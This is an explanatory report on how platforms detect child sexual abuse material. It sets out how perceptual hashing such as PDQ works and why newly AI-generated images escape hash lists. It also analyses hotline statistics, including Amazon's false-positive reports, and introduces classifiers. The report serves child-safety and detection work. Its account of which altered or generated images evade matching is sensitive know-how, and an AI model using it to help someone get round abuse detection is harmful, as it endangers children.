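# Why matching against known images fails for new AI-generated material, and what can replace it

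## Known and unseen material: how platforms detect illegal images

Many online services, from social networks to cloud storage, automatically check the images users upload for illegal content. The most developed checks are for child sexual abuse material (CSAM), meaning images or videos that show the sexual abuse or exploitation of a child. For years the main method has been to compare uploads with a list of known material, meaning images that a person has already examined and judged illegal. Software reduces each of these images to a short digital fingerprint called a hash, and platforms compare the hash of each new upload with the hashes on the list.

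Illegal material that is not yet on a list of known images is called novel material. It may be a new photograph, a heavily edited older picture, or a synthetic image, which a generative AI model produced in whole or in part. Novel material existed long before image generators, but they have made it much easier to produce. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, more than 182,000 reports in 2025 involved people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it. Because a newly made image is not yet on any list, platforms look for novel material with classifiers, trained models that score how likely an image is to belong to a category.

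The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), a private US nonprofit, has run the CyberTipline, a reporting line for platforms and the public, since 1998. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a nonprofit based in Britain, assesses reports of abuse imagery, works to have the imagery removed and supplies a hash list to companies. According to its *Annual Report 2025*, the IWF assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed that 311,610 contained or led to CSAM. Platforms file nearly all CyberTipline reports. More than 2,000 companies have registered with NCMEC, but just over 300 reported anything in 2025, and five of them accounted for over three-quarters of the total. In the United States, the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces, which are groups of agencies, receive CyberTipline reports and do much of the police work.

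### From upload to police

Suppose someone uploads a photograph to an online storage account. The service computes the photograph's hash and compares it with one or more lists. By the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 companies that had chosen to use them. Its analysts review each item at least three times before listing it. IWF's *All-time hash data* records 3,224,085 hashes on the IWF's list at the same date, and 54 IWF member organisations subscribed to the list. Human assessors grade every item on it, and a separate quality team reviews their work.

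The system flags a photograph if its hash matches that of a known illegal image. Some companies also run a classifier on photographs that don't match, and flag those that score high enough.

A person may then look at the image. Google's public help page *What is CSAM?* states that specialist teams confirm any material its classifiers flag as previously unseen CSAM. In *How we detect, remove and report child sexual abuse material*, Jasper (2022), the Google executive in charge of trust and safety operations, wrote that reviewers checked each newly flagged image before Google reported it. Reviewers also helped to confirm hash matches, and Google independently examined every hash it received from outside before using it. This is one company's careful practice. US law does not require a company to have an employee view an image before reporting it.

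The company then acts on the image and often on the account. In the first half of 2022, Google made over a million reports to NCMEC and suspended about 270,000 accounts. Users can appeal a suspension, and a member of Google's child safety team reviews the case.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022) requires a company that obtains actual knowledge of apparent CSAM to report it to the CyberTipline as soon as reasonably possible. It does not require the company to monitor its users or search for such material, so US platforms that scan uploads do so by choice. Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers* sets out the amendments that Congress passed in 2024. These extended the reporting duty to cover child sex trafficking and online enticement, raised the maximum fine for failing to report to $1 million, and lengthened the time a company must preserve a report's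 contents from 90 days to a year.

The company largely decides what to include in the report, which can contain the image, the user's email and internet addresses, and the time of the upload. NCMEC received 21.3 million reports in 2025. It classes a report as a "referral" if the company has supplied enough information for police to act, and as "informational" if the report has too little detail or the image is a viral one that many people have already reported. In more than a tenth of the reports from industry, NCMEC could not work out where the offence had happened.

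NCMEC's systems recognise files its analysts have already labelled, which frees the analysts to work on newer imagery. According to Pfefferkorn in *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*, NCMEC then tries to establish where the user is, may also try to locate the victim, and sends the report to the relevant police agency. That agency is usually abroad, since 77% of the 2025 reports concerned uploads by users outside the United States. Police then decide whether to investigate, and must use legal process to get more information from the platform.

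When reviewers confirm that a novel image is CSAM, its hash can go on a shared list. Every platform that uses the list can then recognise copies of the image, so it no longer counts as novel.

### Two tasks and two tools

The automated check at the start of this path does two jobs, matching known images and detecting new ones, which public argument about "scanning" often confuses. Sexton (2026), the IWF's chief technology officer, complains of this in *Separating fact from fiction*, which reduces hash matching to the question "is this number in the database" and lists the detection of previously unknown imagery as a separate tool with a separate purpose. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind*, a guide for software developers, also separates perceptual hash matching for known CSAM from classifiers for novel CSAM. A perceptual hash changes little when someone resizes or compresses the image.

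| | Recognising a known item | Judging a novel item |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | Perceptual hash and hash list | Classifier |
| What the tool returns | A match or no match | A score |
| When a person first judges the image | Before the upload | After the flag, if at all |

The British regulator Ofcom also treats the two jobs separately. Its codes of practice already recommended hash matching for some services. Ofcom's *Online Safety* (2026), a statement of 16 November, widened that recommendation and also recommended that certain services use technology that can detect previously unidentified CSAM images. Martin (2026) reported in *UK leaves client-side scanning out of new child safety rules* that the new measure applies to large platforms and only to content that users share publicly. It would take effect in February 2027 if Parliament approves. Britain is thus moving towards expecting large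 platforms to judge unseen images, while US law does not require them to check even for known ones.

Both real photographs and AI-generated images can be known or novel. A photograph of abuse that is happening now is novel, and it may be the most urgent image in the system because police could still reach the child. AI-generated images can become known in the same way as photographs. UK law treats an AI-generated image as a photograph if it cannot be told apart from one, and IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* confirms that such images go on the hash list after assessment. The IWF assessed 4,586 AI-generated images as realistic CSAM in 2025. NCMEC also offers companies a list of AI-generated CSAM. The problem with generated images is that new ones can appear faster than people can assess them.

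In October 2022, before image generators were in wide use, Jasper said that approximately 90% of the imagery Google reported matched known items. This figure covers only what Google found. Copies of listed images are easy to detect, so they will make up most of what is found whatever else is in circulation. *Expanding our AI tools and partnerships to combat CSAM* (Brooks, 2026) states that automated detection accounted for 99.57% of the content Google reported in the second half of 2025, but this figure combines matching and machine learning, so it does not show how much each contributed.

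### Lists for other kinds of image

Platforms also share hashes of other harmful material. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), a nonprofit whose members are technology companies, runs a hash database of terrorist and violent extremist content. GIFCT's *2025 Annual and Transparency Report* (2026) puts the database at about 2.4 million hashes, representing roughly 408,000 distinct items, mostly images. GIFCT had 39 members at the end of 2025, though not all use the database. Removal is not automatic after a match because each company decides under its own rules, and the companies' definitions of terrorist content differ slightly. Ofcom's November statement recommends hash matching for this material too.

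StopNCII, run by the British charity SWGfL, covers intimate images of adults shared without consent. The person in the picture creates the hash on their own device and only the hash leaves it, so platforms can block an image they have never held. UK Safer Internet Centre's *StopNCII.org Being Used to Protect 2,000,000 Images Online* (2025) reports that the service was protecting 2 million images by November 2025. British platforms now have a strong reason to join because Ofcom (2026) gave them until 30 September to have hash matching in place for intimate images, including explicit deepfakes, or to show that they had something equally effective. NCMEC's Take It Down is a similar service for people whose images date from before they turned 18. Both services add hashes at the request of the person depicted, whereas trained reviewers decide what goes on the CSAM lists.

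CSAM is nevertheless the best case for studying the move from matching to judging, mainly because the image itself provides more of the evidence needed to judge it. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding hash list sizes* points out that context often determines whether terrorist content breaks a platform's rules or the law. About three-quarters of the GIFCT hashes with a behaviour label are listed for glorifying terrorist acts, and the same footage might glorify an attack in one post and report it in another. For intimate images, the deciding factor is consent, which the image can't show. Neither a caption nor consent makes a sexual abuse image of a child lawful to post. CSAM also has an international standard, the Interpol Baseline, and the IWF notes that material meeting it is illegal in all 196 Interpol member countries.

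The tools for detecting CSAM images are also more developed than those for other illegal content. In 2025, Ofcom proposed that platforms also detect fraud automatically, but it dropped the plan. Martin reports that Ofcom had "a high degree of confidence" only in the tools for CSAM images. If judging unseen images proves difficult for CSAM, there is little reason to expect better results where the law is vaguer and the tools are weaker.

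### Four ways to count mistakes

Both tools make errors, and "99% accurate" means little unless the reader knows which errors were counted. For example, suppose a service checks 1,000 images, of which 40 are illegal (these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy).

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Lawful | 24 | 936 | 960 |
| Total | 60 | 940 | 1,000 |

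Prevalence is the share of scanned items that are illegal, here 40 of 1,000, or 4%. Recall is the share of illegal items that the system flags, 36 of 40, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of lawful items that the system flags, 24 of 960, or 2.5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are illegal, 36 of 60, or 60%.

The false-positive rate and precision are easy to confuse because both depend on the same 24 wrongly flagged images. Although the false-positive rate is only 2.5%, 40% of the flagged images in the example are lawful, because the service handles far more lawful images than illegal ones. The false-positive rate matters more to users whose images are lawful, while precision matters more to the reviewer who checks the flagged images. Recall is the hardest of the four measures to establish in practice, because outside a test set that people have already labelled, nobody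 knows about missed images like the 4 in the top row.

Real platforms also face a far lower prevalence than 4%. In 2025, companies compared 12,607,541 images and videos with the IWF's list through a service for smaller firms. IWF's *Image Intercept* reports 16,339 confirmed matches, or about one file in 770. This count covers only known items, so the true prevalence among those files was higher by an unknown amount.

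### What a match carries with it

A hash match is valuable because assessors have already judged the original image. They had time, colleagues to check their work, and sometimes information that is not in the picture. For example, the IWF's assessors often cannot tell by eye whether an older teenager is under 18, so they rely on the British police's Child Abuse Image Database for records of victims whom police have already identified. When a platform finds a copy of the image, it applies the assessors' judgement in a fraction of a second.

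When an image has just been generated, no person has judged it yet, so the platform has no earlier decision to rely on. Instead, a model makes the first estimate of what the image shows. How does this change affect the lawful images that get flagged, the people who must check them and the users who uploaded them?

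## How perceptual hash matching works

Classifiers are needed for images that hash matching can't catch, and matching is a sensible baseline for judging them. With a sound list of known images and a strict threshold, matching should very rarely flag an unrelated picture. A few simple calculations show why, and anyone can check them because Meta has published one of the main algorithms.

### Two kinds of hash

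Most software relies on cryptographic hashes, such as MD5 and SHA-256. These are computed from the raw bytes of a file, and even the smallest change to the file produces a completely different hash. Farid (2021) demonstrated this in *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* by changing "An" to "an" in the article's title, which produced an MD5 hash that did not resemble the first. Two cryptographic hashes can therefore only be usefully compared for an exact match. If they match, the files are almost certainly identical.

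Exact matching misses many copies because they rarely stay identical to the original. A website may compress a photograph or convert it to another format without the user noticing. When a terrorist livestreamed an attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video within 24 hours. Users also circulated edited and re-filmed versions, which exact matching cannot detect.

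Perceptual hashes tolerate small changes because they work on the picture as it appears on the screen. In *Similarity at scale*, Cole (2026) reports how many bits differ between one image's hash and those of several others, using PDQ, Meta's algorithm for producing 256-bit hashes.

| Compared with the original | Bits that differ, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Same image, compressed to 20% of its file size | 2 |
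| Same image, made 75% smaller | 10 |
| Same image, with noise in 40% of its pixels | 14 |
| A different image | 120 |

In the *Fortune* article *Internet Watch Foundation finds 260-fold increase in AI-generated CSAM*, Gioino (2026) confused the two kinds of hash, writing that an invisible change to a single pixel would give a known image a new fingerprint and let it pass undetected. That is true of cryptographic hashes, but platforms use perceptual hashes to recognise such altered copies. In Cole's example, noise in 40% of the pixels changed only about one in twenty bits of the perceptual hash. The article is right that hashing cannot identify a newly generated image, but this is because neither that image nor a near-copy is on a list yet.

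### From a picture to 256 bits

Facebook, the company now called Meta, released PDQ as open code in August 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) presents it as a product of the company's experience of detecting abuse across billions of posts. Meta's technical description, part of which CSDN's *Facebook的PDQ与TMK+PDQF* reproduces, explains the calculation, and the documentation of a later version of the software on pkg.go.dev lists the steps in order:

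1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 by 512 pixels.
2. It turns the picture grey. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, and the software combines them into one brightness value, 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue. The weights reflect how bright each colour looks to people.
3. It blurs the picture and reduces it to 64 by 64 pixels. Each remaining pixel is an average of its surroundings, so a slight shift of the picture makes little difference.
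4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which describes the picture as a sum of wave patterns, from broad changes between light and dark down to fine detail. The software keeps the 256 numbers (16 by 16) that measure the broadest patterns and drops the rest.
5. It finds the median of those 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for each of the others. The resulting 256 bits are the hash.

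Compression and resizing mostly change fine detail, which the fourth step discards. The fifth step removes more of their effect, because a number can shift quite a lot without crossing the median. The software also calculates a quality score, which is low for nearly uniform pictures. These have few features to record, so their hashes are a poor basis for a match.

To compare two pictures, the software counts the positions at which their hashes differ. This count, the Hamming distance, runs from 0 to 256. The distance is almost always even because half the bits in nearly every PDQ hash are 1s. When two hashes have the same number of 1s, each position where only the first has a 1 is matched by another where only the second does, so the differences come in pairs.

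The match threshold is the largest distance that still counts as a match. Meta's technical description leaves the choice to whoever runs the system, but reports good results with 30, 20 or less. The PDQ specification recommends 31 or less. Distances are almost always even, so thresholds of 30 and 31 produce nearly the same matches.

Police tested that rule on real case files in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (Dalins, Wilson and Boudry, 2019). They used 225,887 images from ten Australian investigations, all of which police had reviewed and classed as child exploitation material. They converted each image to a randomly chosen format and compared its hash with the original's. The distance was within 30 for 99.96% of the images, and the hash was unchanged for about 95%. Nearly all thumbnails 256 pixels long also matched their originals.

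PDQ did much worse when an edit substantially changed the picture itself. An operator can partly make up for this by computing extra hashes for altered versions of an image, but Dalins and colleagues warn that this slows the search and makes false matches more likely.

Matching is also fast and cheap enough for a platform to check every upload. Meta offers platforms free matching software called Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, which can search a list of 10 million photographs in about 30 milliseconds, according to its documentation. In tests in 2021, checking a million images cost about $10.

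### PhotoDNA and video

Microsoft and its partners developed PhotoDNA, the best-known perceptual hash for CSAM. Microsoft first deployed it in 2009 on Bing and its cloud storage service, and Facebook adopted it in 2010, Twitter in 2011 and Google in 2016. Ofcom's *Perceptual hashing technology* places PhotoDNA and PDQ in different families. PhotoDNA divides a picture into blocks, calculates numbers for each block and strings them together, whereas PDQ analyses the whole picture as waves.

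Microsoft provides PhotoDNA for free but requires users to sign a licence and largely limits it to organisations that deal directly with child exploitation material. McKeown and Buchanan (2023), in *Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques*, call it the de facto standard for detecting CSAM, but they left it out of their tests because they could not readily get it. Much of the public evidence on accuracy therefore concerns PDQ and other open algorithms. Keeping the details of PhotoDNA secret makes it harder to evade, but it also means that outsiders must largely take its error rate on trust.

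Matching videos takes more work than matching images. A three-minute video at 30 frames a second contains 5,400 frames, and storing a hash for every one would quickly make a hash list very long. Meta's TMK+PDQF samples 15 frames a second and computes a version of PDQ for each that keeps the 256 numbers instead of reducing them to bits. It then combines these numbers into one signature for the whole video that reflects both the content and the order of the frames. Meta also publishes a simpler method, vPDQ, which treats two videos as a match if they share enough similar frames.

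### How often unrelated pictures match

The expected number of false matches follows from a short formula:

expected false matches = uploads × list entries × p

Here p is the chance that the hashes of two unrelated pictures fall within the match threshold. If a service receives a billion images a day and compares each one with a list of 10 million hashes, slightly fewer than NCMEC shares, it makes 10¹⁶ comparisons a day. Even a tiny p could then produce many false matches.

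If hashes were random strings of 256 bits, p would be easy to calculate. Two random strings are equally likely to agree or differ at each position, and a match at a threshold of 31 means that they differ at no more than 31 of the 256 positions. The number of ways this can happen, divided by the 2²⁵⁶ possible outcomes, gives a p of roughly 10⁻³⁷. That would give the service an expected 10⁻²¹ false matches a day, which is effectively none.

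Many real pictures, however, share a layout, such as a head and shoulders against a plain background, so their hashes tend to have some of the same bits. Dalins and colleagues checked how often each bit was a 1 and found some bias, particularly among the abuse images. The formula still holds for real pictures, but nobody can calculate p by treating each bit as a coin toss.

McKeown and Buchanan's measurements show that the random model fails for the closest pairs. They took a million photographs from Flickr, removed exact duplicates and compared about 50 million random pairs. The PDQ distances had a mean of 128 bits and a standard deviation of about 8, almost exactly what random strings would give. Yet the closest pair differed by only 10 bits. The chance that any given pair of random strings would be that close is below 10⁻⁵⁹.

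That pair may well have been two near-copies of one photograph, in which case the match was correct. But if the pictures really were unrelated, one false match in 50 million pairs would mean 200 million false matches a day for the service in the example, which makes 10¹⁶ comparisons a day. Even if no pair had matched, 50 million comparisons would be far too few to distinguish a p of 10⁻¹⁰ from a p of 10⁻³⁷, and a p of 10⁻¹⁰ would still give the service a million false matches a day.

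A platform therefore has to measure errors on its own system. It can compare a large set of lawful images against the whole list and count how many get flagged, which gives the false-positive rate per image. Farid considers even a rate of one in 10,000 untenable for a large platform. At a billion lawful images a day, that rate would mean 100,000 wrong flags daily. The measured rate applies only to the list and threshold used in the test. The rate tends to rise as the list grows, because each upload has more chances to match something by accident.

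The false-positive rate also rises as the threshold loosens. *Re-purposing Perceptual Hashing based Client Side Scanning for Physical Surveillance* (2022) reports a rate of 1% when PDQ accepts distances of up to 32.5% of the bits, or about 83 out of 256. At that rate, the service in the example would wrongly flag 10 million images a day. Platforms may still want a somewhat looser threshold because it also catches more altered copies.

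### What a match proves

The software detects only that two pictures are nearly the same, which Meta's documentation accurately calls "copy detection". Assessors have already judged what the original shows, which is why Sexton can write that if a number is in the database, "we know the content is an image of a child being sexually abused".

The software checks only whether an image matches a known one, so a reviewer can verify a match by comparing the two pictures side by side. Auditors can also inspect the items on a list. Farid counts this as an advantage over classifiers, where the reasons for a decision are much harder to examine.

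Sexton's sentence is nearly true for an exact match with a correct entry. For a perceptual match, its accuracy also depends on the threshold. Sexton accepts that errors happen and calls for strong redress mechanisms for false positives.

An error in the list does more damage than a chance match. If an assessor lists a lawful picture by mistake, the software will match every copy of it on every platform that uses the list. The false-match formula does not count these errors, and a stricter threshold does not prevent them. Video lists carry a particular risk because many videos contain black frames or standard opening credits. Farid warns that unless these are removed before hashing, innocent videos with the same frames could match.

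Only a person who looks at the picture again can discover a wrong entry, so Google has good reason to check every hash it receives from outside. The correction then has to reach platforms quickly. Facebook's *Goals and non-goals*, a design document for Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, sets a target for the software to stop matching a hash less than ten minutes after an operator disables it. Disabling the hash prevents new flags, but the platform still has to find and restore any accounts it suspended because of the wrong entry.

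### The Amazon reports

Amazon's reports are an example of what a loose threshold can do. The CyberTipline's standard form has a checkbox marked "Generative AI". In July 2025 *The New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in the first half of the year, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. Amazon had filed 380,000 of the 2025 reports. The newspaper ran the story under a headline saying that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse were flooding the internet, and the press release for a US Senate bill later cited the article as evidence that such material was spreading at an alarming rate.

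In January 2026 Bloomberg discovered that all 380,000 of Amazon's reports were hash matches with known CSAM, which Amazon had found by scanning the data it used to train its AI models. Amazon said none of the reports concerned AI-generated material, so at least 78% of the reports with the box ticked in that half-year involved no AI-generated CSAM. Riana Pfefferkorn, a Stanford researcher who had studied AI-generated CSAM, discussed Bloomberg's findings the same day in an open letter (*Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*).

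Many of the reports may not have involved CSAM at all. An Amazon spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company deliberately used "an over-inclusive threshold for scanning, which yields a high percentage of false positives". Amazon believed it had over-reported to avoid missing anything. Given the volume, Pfefferkorn thinks Amazon probably filed the reports automatically, without anyone checking the matches first.

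A loose threshold is sensible for cleaning training data because wrongly discarding a lawful picture does little harm. Reporting a suspected crime needs a stricter threshold. Amazon could have discarded every picture that matched under the loose threshold and reported only the closest matches, or those a person had confirmed.

NCMEC could not tell the true matches from the false ones. It told Pfefferkorn that Amazon's reports contained neither the file nor its hash value, and did not say where or how Amazon had found the match. Without the file or the hash, NCMEC could not trace a match back to the listed image. "They choose not to give detail," it wrote. It had learned of the false positives only the week before.

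Pfefferkorn blames both organisations, arguing that Amazon should not have knowingly sent hundreds of thousands of reports that were "useless at best and false positives at worst", and that a few sentences of explanation at the start would have prevented the confusion. Pfefferkorn does credit Amazon for screening its training data at all.

NCMEC had known for at least a year that companies ticked the box for very different reasons. Some meant a generated image, while others meant a text prompt asking for one, or a known image that a user had tried to upload to an AI tool. NCMEC did not explain this when it wrote publicly about an "alarming increase" in AI-related reports. It had also seen reports from Amazon's AI division jump from an average of 84 a day in 2024 to more than 2,000. Pfefferkorn does not know whether NCMEC asked why and got no answer, or never asked.

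A better reporting form would have prevented most of the public misunderstanding, but it would not have prevented any false matches. Pfefferkorn also points out that the reporting system has no field for a perceptual hash or a PhotoDNA match number. Such a field would let NCMEC check a match against the list. NCMEC replied that it had begun rebuilding the system, which would take several years and allow more detailed reports, but that companies would still decide almost entirely what to include.

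## Why newly generated images escape a hash list

Because hash matching only finds copies of listed images, the share of illegal uploads it catches is the product of two numbers:

share caught = k × m

Here k is the share of illegal uploads that are copies of listed items, and m is the share of those copies that the software matches. A better hash raises m but not k, which depends on what people upload and how quickly hotlines (organisations such as NCMEC and the IWF that receive and assess reports) can list it.

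Suppose a platform receives 100 illegal images a month. Half are copies of listed images, and the software matches 98% of those copies. The platform then starts receiving another 150 images a month that are AI-generated and on no list. These figures are invented to illustrate the formula.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of listed images | 50 | 50 |
| Images on no list | 50 | 200 |
| k | 0.5 | 0.2 |
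| Images caught (m = 0.98) | 49 | 49 |
| Share caught | 49% | about 20% |
| Images missed | 51 | 201 |

Matching catches the same 49 images in both months, but the number it misses has roughly quadrupled. Even a perfect hash would catch only one more image, 50 out of 250.

Loosening the match threshold would not help, because a newly generated picture is usually no closer to the listed images than any other unrelated picture is. McKeown and Buchanan measured a mean PDQ distance of 128 bits, with a standard deviation of about 8. If the distances follow a bell curve, the closest of 10 million list entries will typically differ from a new picture by about 86 bits. A threshold loose enough to match at that distance would also flag most lawful pictures, since their closest entries are about as far away.

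The real value of k is hard to establish. NCMEC's *Briefly*, a policy paper on minimum safety measures, notes that platforms do not usually disclose how many images each tool found. Google estimates that about 90% of the imagery it reports is known, but k is the known share of everything illegal that users upload, so it could be far from 90%. Suppose m is 0.98 and Google reports only what its tools flag. Given Google's estimate, k would be 89% if its classifier catches 90% of unlisted images, but 31% if the classifier catches only 5% of them.

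### Delay and cost

Every new illegal image, whether a real photograph or AI-generated, is missing from hash lists when it first appears. Someone has to find or report it, analysts have to confirm it, and platforms have to load the updated list. Matching misses every copy that users upload before then. If people upload an image 20 times and the first five uploads come before the list is updated, matching can catch at most 15. It can't catch an image that someone uploads only once.

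This delay matters more with generators because they can produce many different images while analysts are still assessing the first. According to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, simple prompts can produce new abusive imagery "within seconds". At an assumed rate of one image every ten seconds, one computer would make 8,640 in a day. If a hotline listed the first image after 24 hours, platforms could block copies of it but none of the other 8,639.

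Each new listing also takes up trained analysts' time, while someone who already has the hardware and skills can generate another image with almost no effort or money. The IWF says that many of the images it sees required powerful hardware and techniques that take months to master, but most of that expense and effort goes into getting started.

### Three degrees of novelty

How well matching works depends on whether an upload is a copy of a listed image, a photograph of a real child altered with AI, or a wholly generated image.

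Matching works well for copies of listed images. The software compares hashes, so it doesn't matter whether a camera or a generator produced the original.

Whether an altered photograph matches a hash list depends on the original and on how much of it has changed. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds detection tools, told Gioino that offenders alter both existing abuse images and innocent photographs, such as a picture from a school football team's web page. If the original is a listed abuse image and the change is small, the hashes may still match. If the change is larger, the software treats the result as a new picture.

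If the original is an innocent photograph, it is not on any list, and it should not be, because the software would then flag every lawful copy. Listing the altered version also carries some risk. A perceptual hash tolerates small differences, so if the alteration left most of the picture unchanged, the innocent original could match the listed version. A reviewer who compared the two would see the difference, but a platform that reports matches automatically could report a parent for sharing a lawful photograph of their own child.

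A wholly generated image has no single original to match. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) showed in *Position*, using harmless pictures, that generators can do more than reproduce their training images. They trained a model on pictures of people with blond hair and separate pictures of people wearing glasses. The model could then produce blond people wearing glasses, a combination absent from its training pictures. Matching will miss a newly generated image until a hotline adds its hash to the list, and can then recognise copies.

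A wholly generated image can still show a real child. The IWF found subscription services whose image models were clearly based on the likenesses of known abuse victims. An analyst may recognise the child immediately, but the hash is computed from the layout of the picture, not the child's identity, so a newly generated image does not match the listed hashes of the victim's original images.

### What the hotlines have counted

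In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated items (4,586 still images and 3,443 videos) as realistic child sexual abuse, according to its *Harm without limits* (2026). Its *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reports a 14% increase over 2024.

Although the total rose only modestly, the number of AI-generated videos the IWF found grew about 260-fold, from 13 in 2024. Its total of 15,036 items over the two years implies that still images fell by about a third, from roughly 7,000. The *Fortune* headline on Gioino's article, however, applied the 260-fold increase to all AI-generated CSAM.

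The IWF cautions that its video count depends partly on where its analysts look and what the public reports. It also suggests that people may have moved from still images to videos as more open-source video models became available in 2025.

The IWF then assessed 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026, 40% more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025, according to the bdnews24.com report *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026). Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the 2025 figure as 4,512, whereas the IWF's own page on that year has 4,586, but even the larger figure would make the increase 38%. The new count covers only still images, according to InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026), so it isn't comparable with the 8,029 images and videos of 2025. Part of the rise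 may be a recovery from the dip in 2025, although the half-year count is already close to the total for 2024.

The IWF probably sees only a fraction of what exists, because its analysts cannot see material that people keep on offline devices or share over encrypted networks. Analysts also have to recognise an image as AI-generated before they can count it as such. For some images, they can do so only because they know the victim and know that the scene never happened. A realistic image of a child no analyst recognises could therefore be counted as an ordinary photograph.

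NCMEC's figures are much larger, but they count reports, not images. In April 2026, NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, a page of statistics and advice, gave a total of 1.5 million AI-related reports for 2025. Of these, 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division and contained nothing that police could act on. By August, NCMEC had changed the total to "more than 400,000", which is what remains without Amazon's reports. The August page breaks them down as follows:

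| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Users who used AI to alter or otherwise engage with a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ |
| Users who tried to generate CSAM by uploading a file and entering text prompts | 30,000+ |
| CSAM that companies found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Users who generated or possessed AI-generated CSAM | 7,000+ |
| Other uses of AI, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
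| Some connection with AI, but too little detail to say what | 200,000+ |

The April version gave 133,000 for the last row, leaving about 70,000 reports unaccounted for. With the newer figure, the categories roughly add up to the total, but about half of the reports don't make clear how anyone used AI.

NCMEC attributes 182,000 reports to people who possessed AI-generated CSAM, made it or tried to make it. That figure is the sum of the 145,000, 30,000 and 7,000 in the table. Most of these reports therefore concern a user who brought an existing file to an AI tool. Only the 7,000 clearly involve material that a generator had already produced.

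Researchers have misread these statistics too. Kale and colleagues write that NCMEC received more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material in the first half of 2025, up from 7,000 in 2023 and 2024. But most of the 2025 reports were Amazon's matches with known material, and NCMEC's own figures for 2023 and 2024 add up to about 71,700. The growth was real but much smaller than this comparison suggests.

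NCMEC's count of files is a better guide to the number of synthetic images. Between January 2023 and December 2025, its staff classed more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated. Companies had labelled only about 11,000 that way, even though the reporting form has had an option for it since October 2023. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, suggest reasons including workload and missing technical data. Companies may also fear mislabelling an image of a real child in immediate danger as AI-generated. Google has since started tagging AI-generated CSAM automatically in its reports, which should make later counts more complete.

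### What matching still does well

Synthetic images are still a small part of what hotlines handle. They made up 1% of the 449,298 images the IWF confirmed as child sexual abuse in 2025. Even at the pace of early 2026, they would account for less than 3% of a yearly total that size. The share is smaller still at NCMEC, where AI-generated files would have made up less than 0.3% of the images and videos companies sent in 2025, even if all 158,000 had arrived that year.

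If k were 0.5, adding 1% of new synthetic images would lower it only to 0.495. The drop to 0.2 in the earlier example shows what could happen when images are easy to generate, but these counts do not suggest that it has happened. However, NCMEC receives nearly all its reports from platforms. If a platform relies on matching alone, it will not report a newly generated image unless someone notices it, so NCMEC's count will be too low.

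Old images also continue to circulate in huge numbers. Companies sent NCMEC 29.4 million images and 26.3 million videos in 2025. Only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos were unique, and the rest were repeats. Matching is best at finding repeats, so they are probably less common among all illegal uploads than in these reports. Images of one child have appeared in submissions to NCMEC more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

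Blocking copies of known images still matters to the people in them, even if new images escape. The IWF cites a 2017 survey by the Canadian Centre for Child Protection in which two-thirds of survivors said the endless circulation of their images was a central source of trauma. A platform that dropped matching because it cannot recognise new images would stop protecting these people without protecting anyone else.

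Matching can also prevent some synthetic images from being made. Many of the reports in NCMEC's table involve a user who gave an AI tool an existing CSAM file. If that file is on a hash list, the company running the tool can block it at upload.

Generated images also circulate, and IWF analysts find them alongside photographs on both the dark web and the ordinary web, where some users advertise the images they make. The IWF and NCMEC already list hashes of such images, and a listing becomes more useful as the image spreads.

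A hash list helps least with images that only a few people see, such as a fake picture of a classmate shared in a small group chat. An analyst may never come across the picture, but the child in it might. Report Remove, a British service, lets under-18s report sexual images of themselves that others have shared or might share. CADE Project's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* states that the service received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 about images that children believed were fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. The count includes other kinds of editing, so some of these images may not have involved AI.

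Children can only report images they know about. For images nobody has reported, NCMEC points to classifiers, which it calls "uniquely capable" of detecting CSAM that is new or has not circulated widely.

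## How classifiers judge images never seen before

A classifier can assess a newly generated picture, whereas a hash list can only catch one that someone has already seen. Developers train the classifier on many labelled examples, and it learns general patterns that it uses to estimate which category a new picture belongs to. The estimate depends heavily on the examples, and very few organisations may lawfully hold examples of CSAM.

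### From labelled examples to a decision

Most image classifiers are neural networks, programs with millions of adjustable numbers. To train one, developers collect images that people have labelled, for example as CSAM or as lawful. The network scores an image, and the training software compares the score with the label and adjusts the network's numbers slightly to reduce the error. The software repeats this many times over the whole collection. Developers keep some labelled images out of training and use them afterwards to test the network.

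The finished classifier then handles each new upload in four steps:

1. The network converts the picture into a list of numbers called features, or an embedding.
2. It combines the features into a score for each category, usually between 0 and 1.
3. The platform compares the score with a threshold.
4. If the score is above the threshold, the platform acts, for example by blocking the image or sending it to a reviewer.

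A perceptual hash such as PDQ also represents a picture as a list of numbers, but it uses a fixed procedure that records the layout of light and dark. A classifier learns its features in training, so they can reflect what the picture shows. Two photographs of different dogs in different gardens will usually have very different PDQ hashes but similar features.

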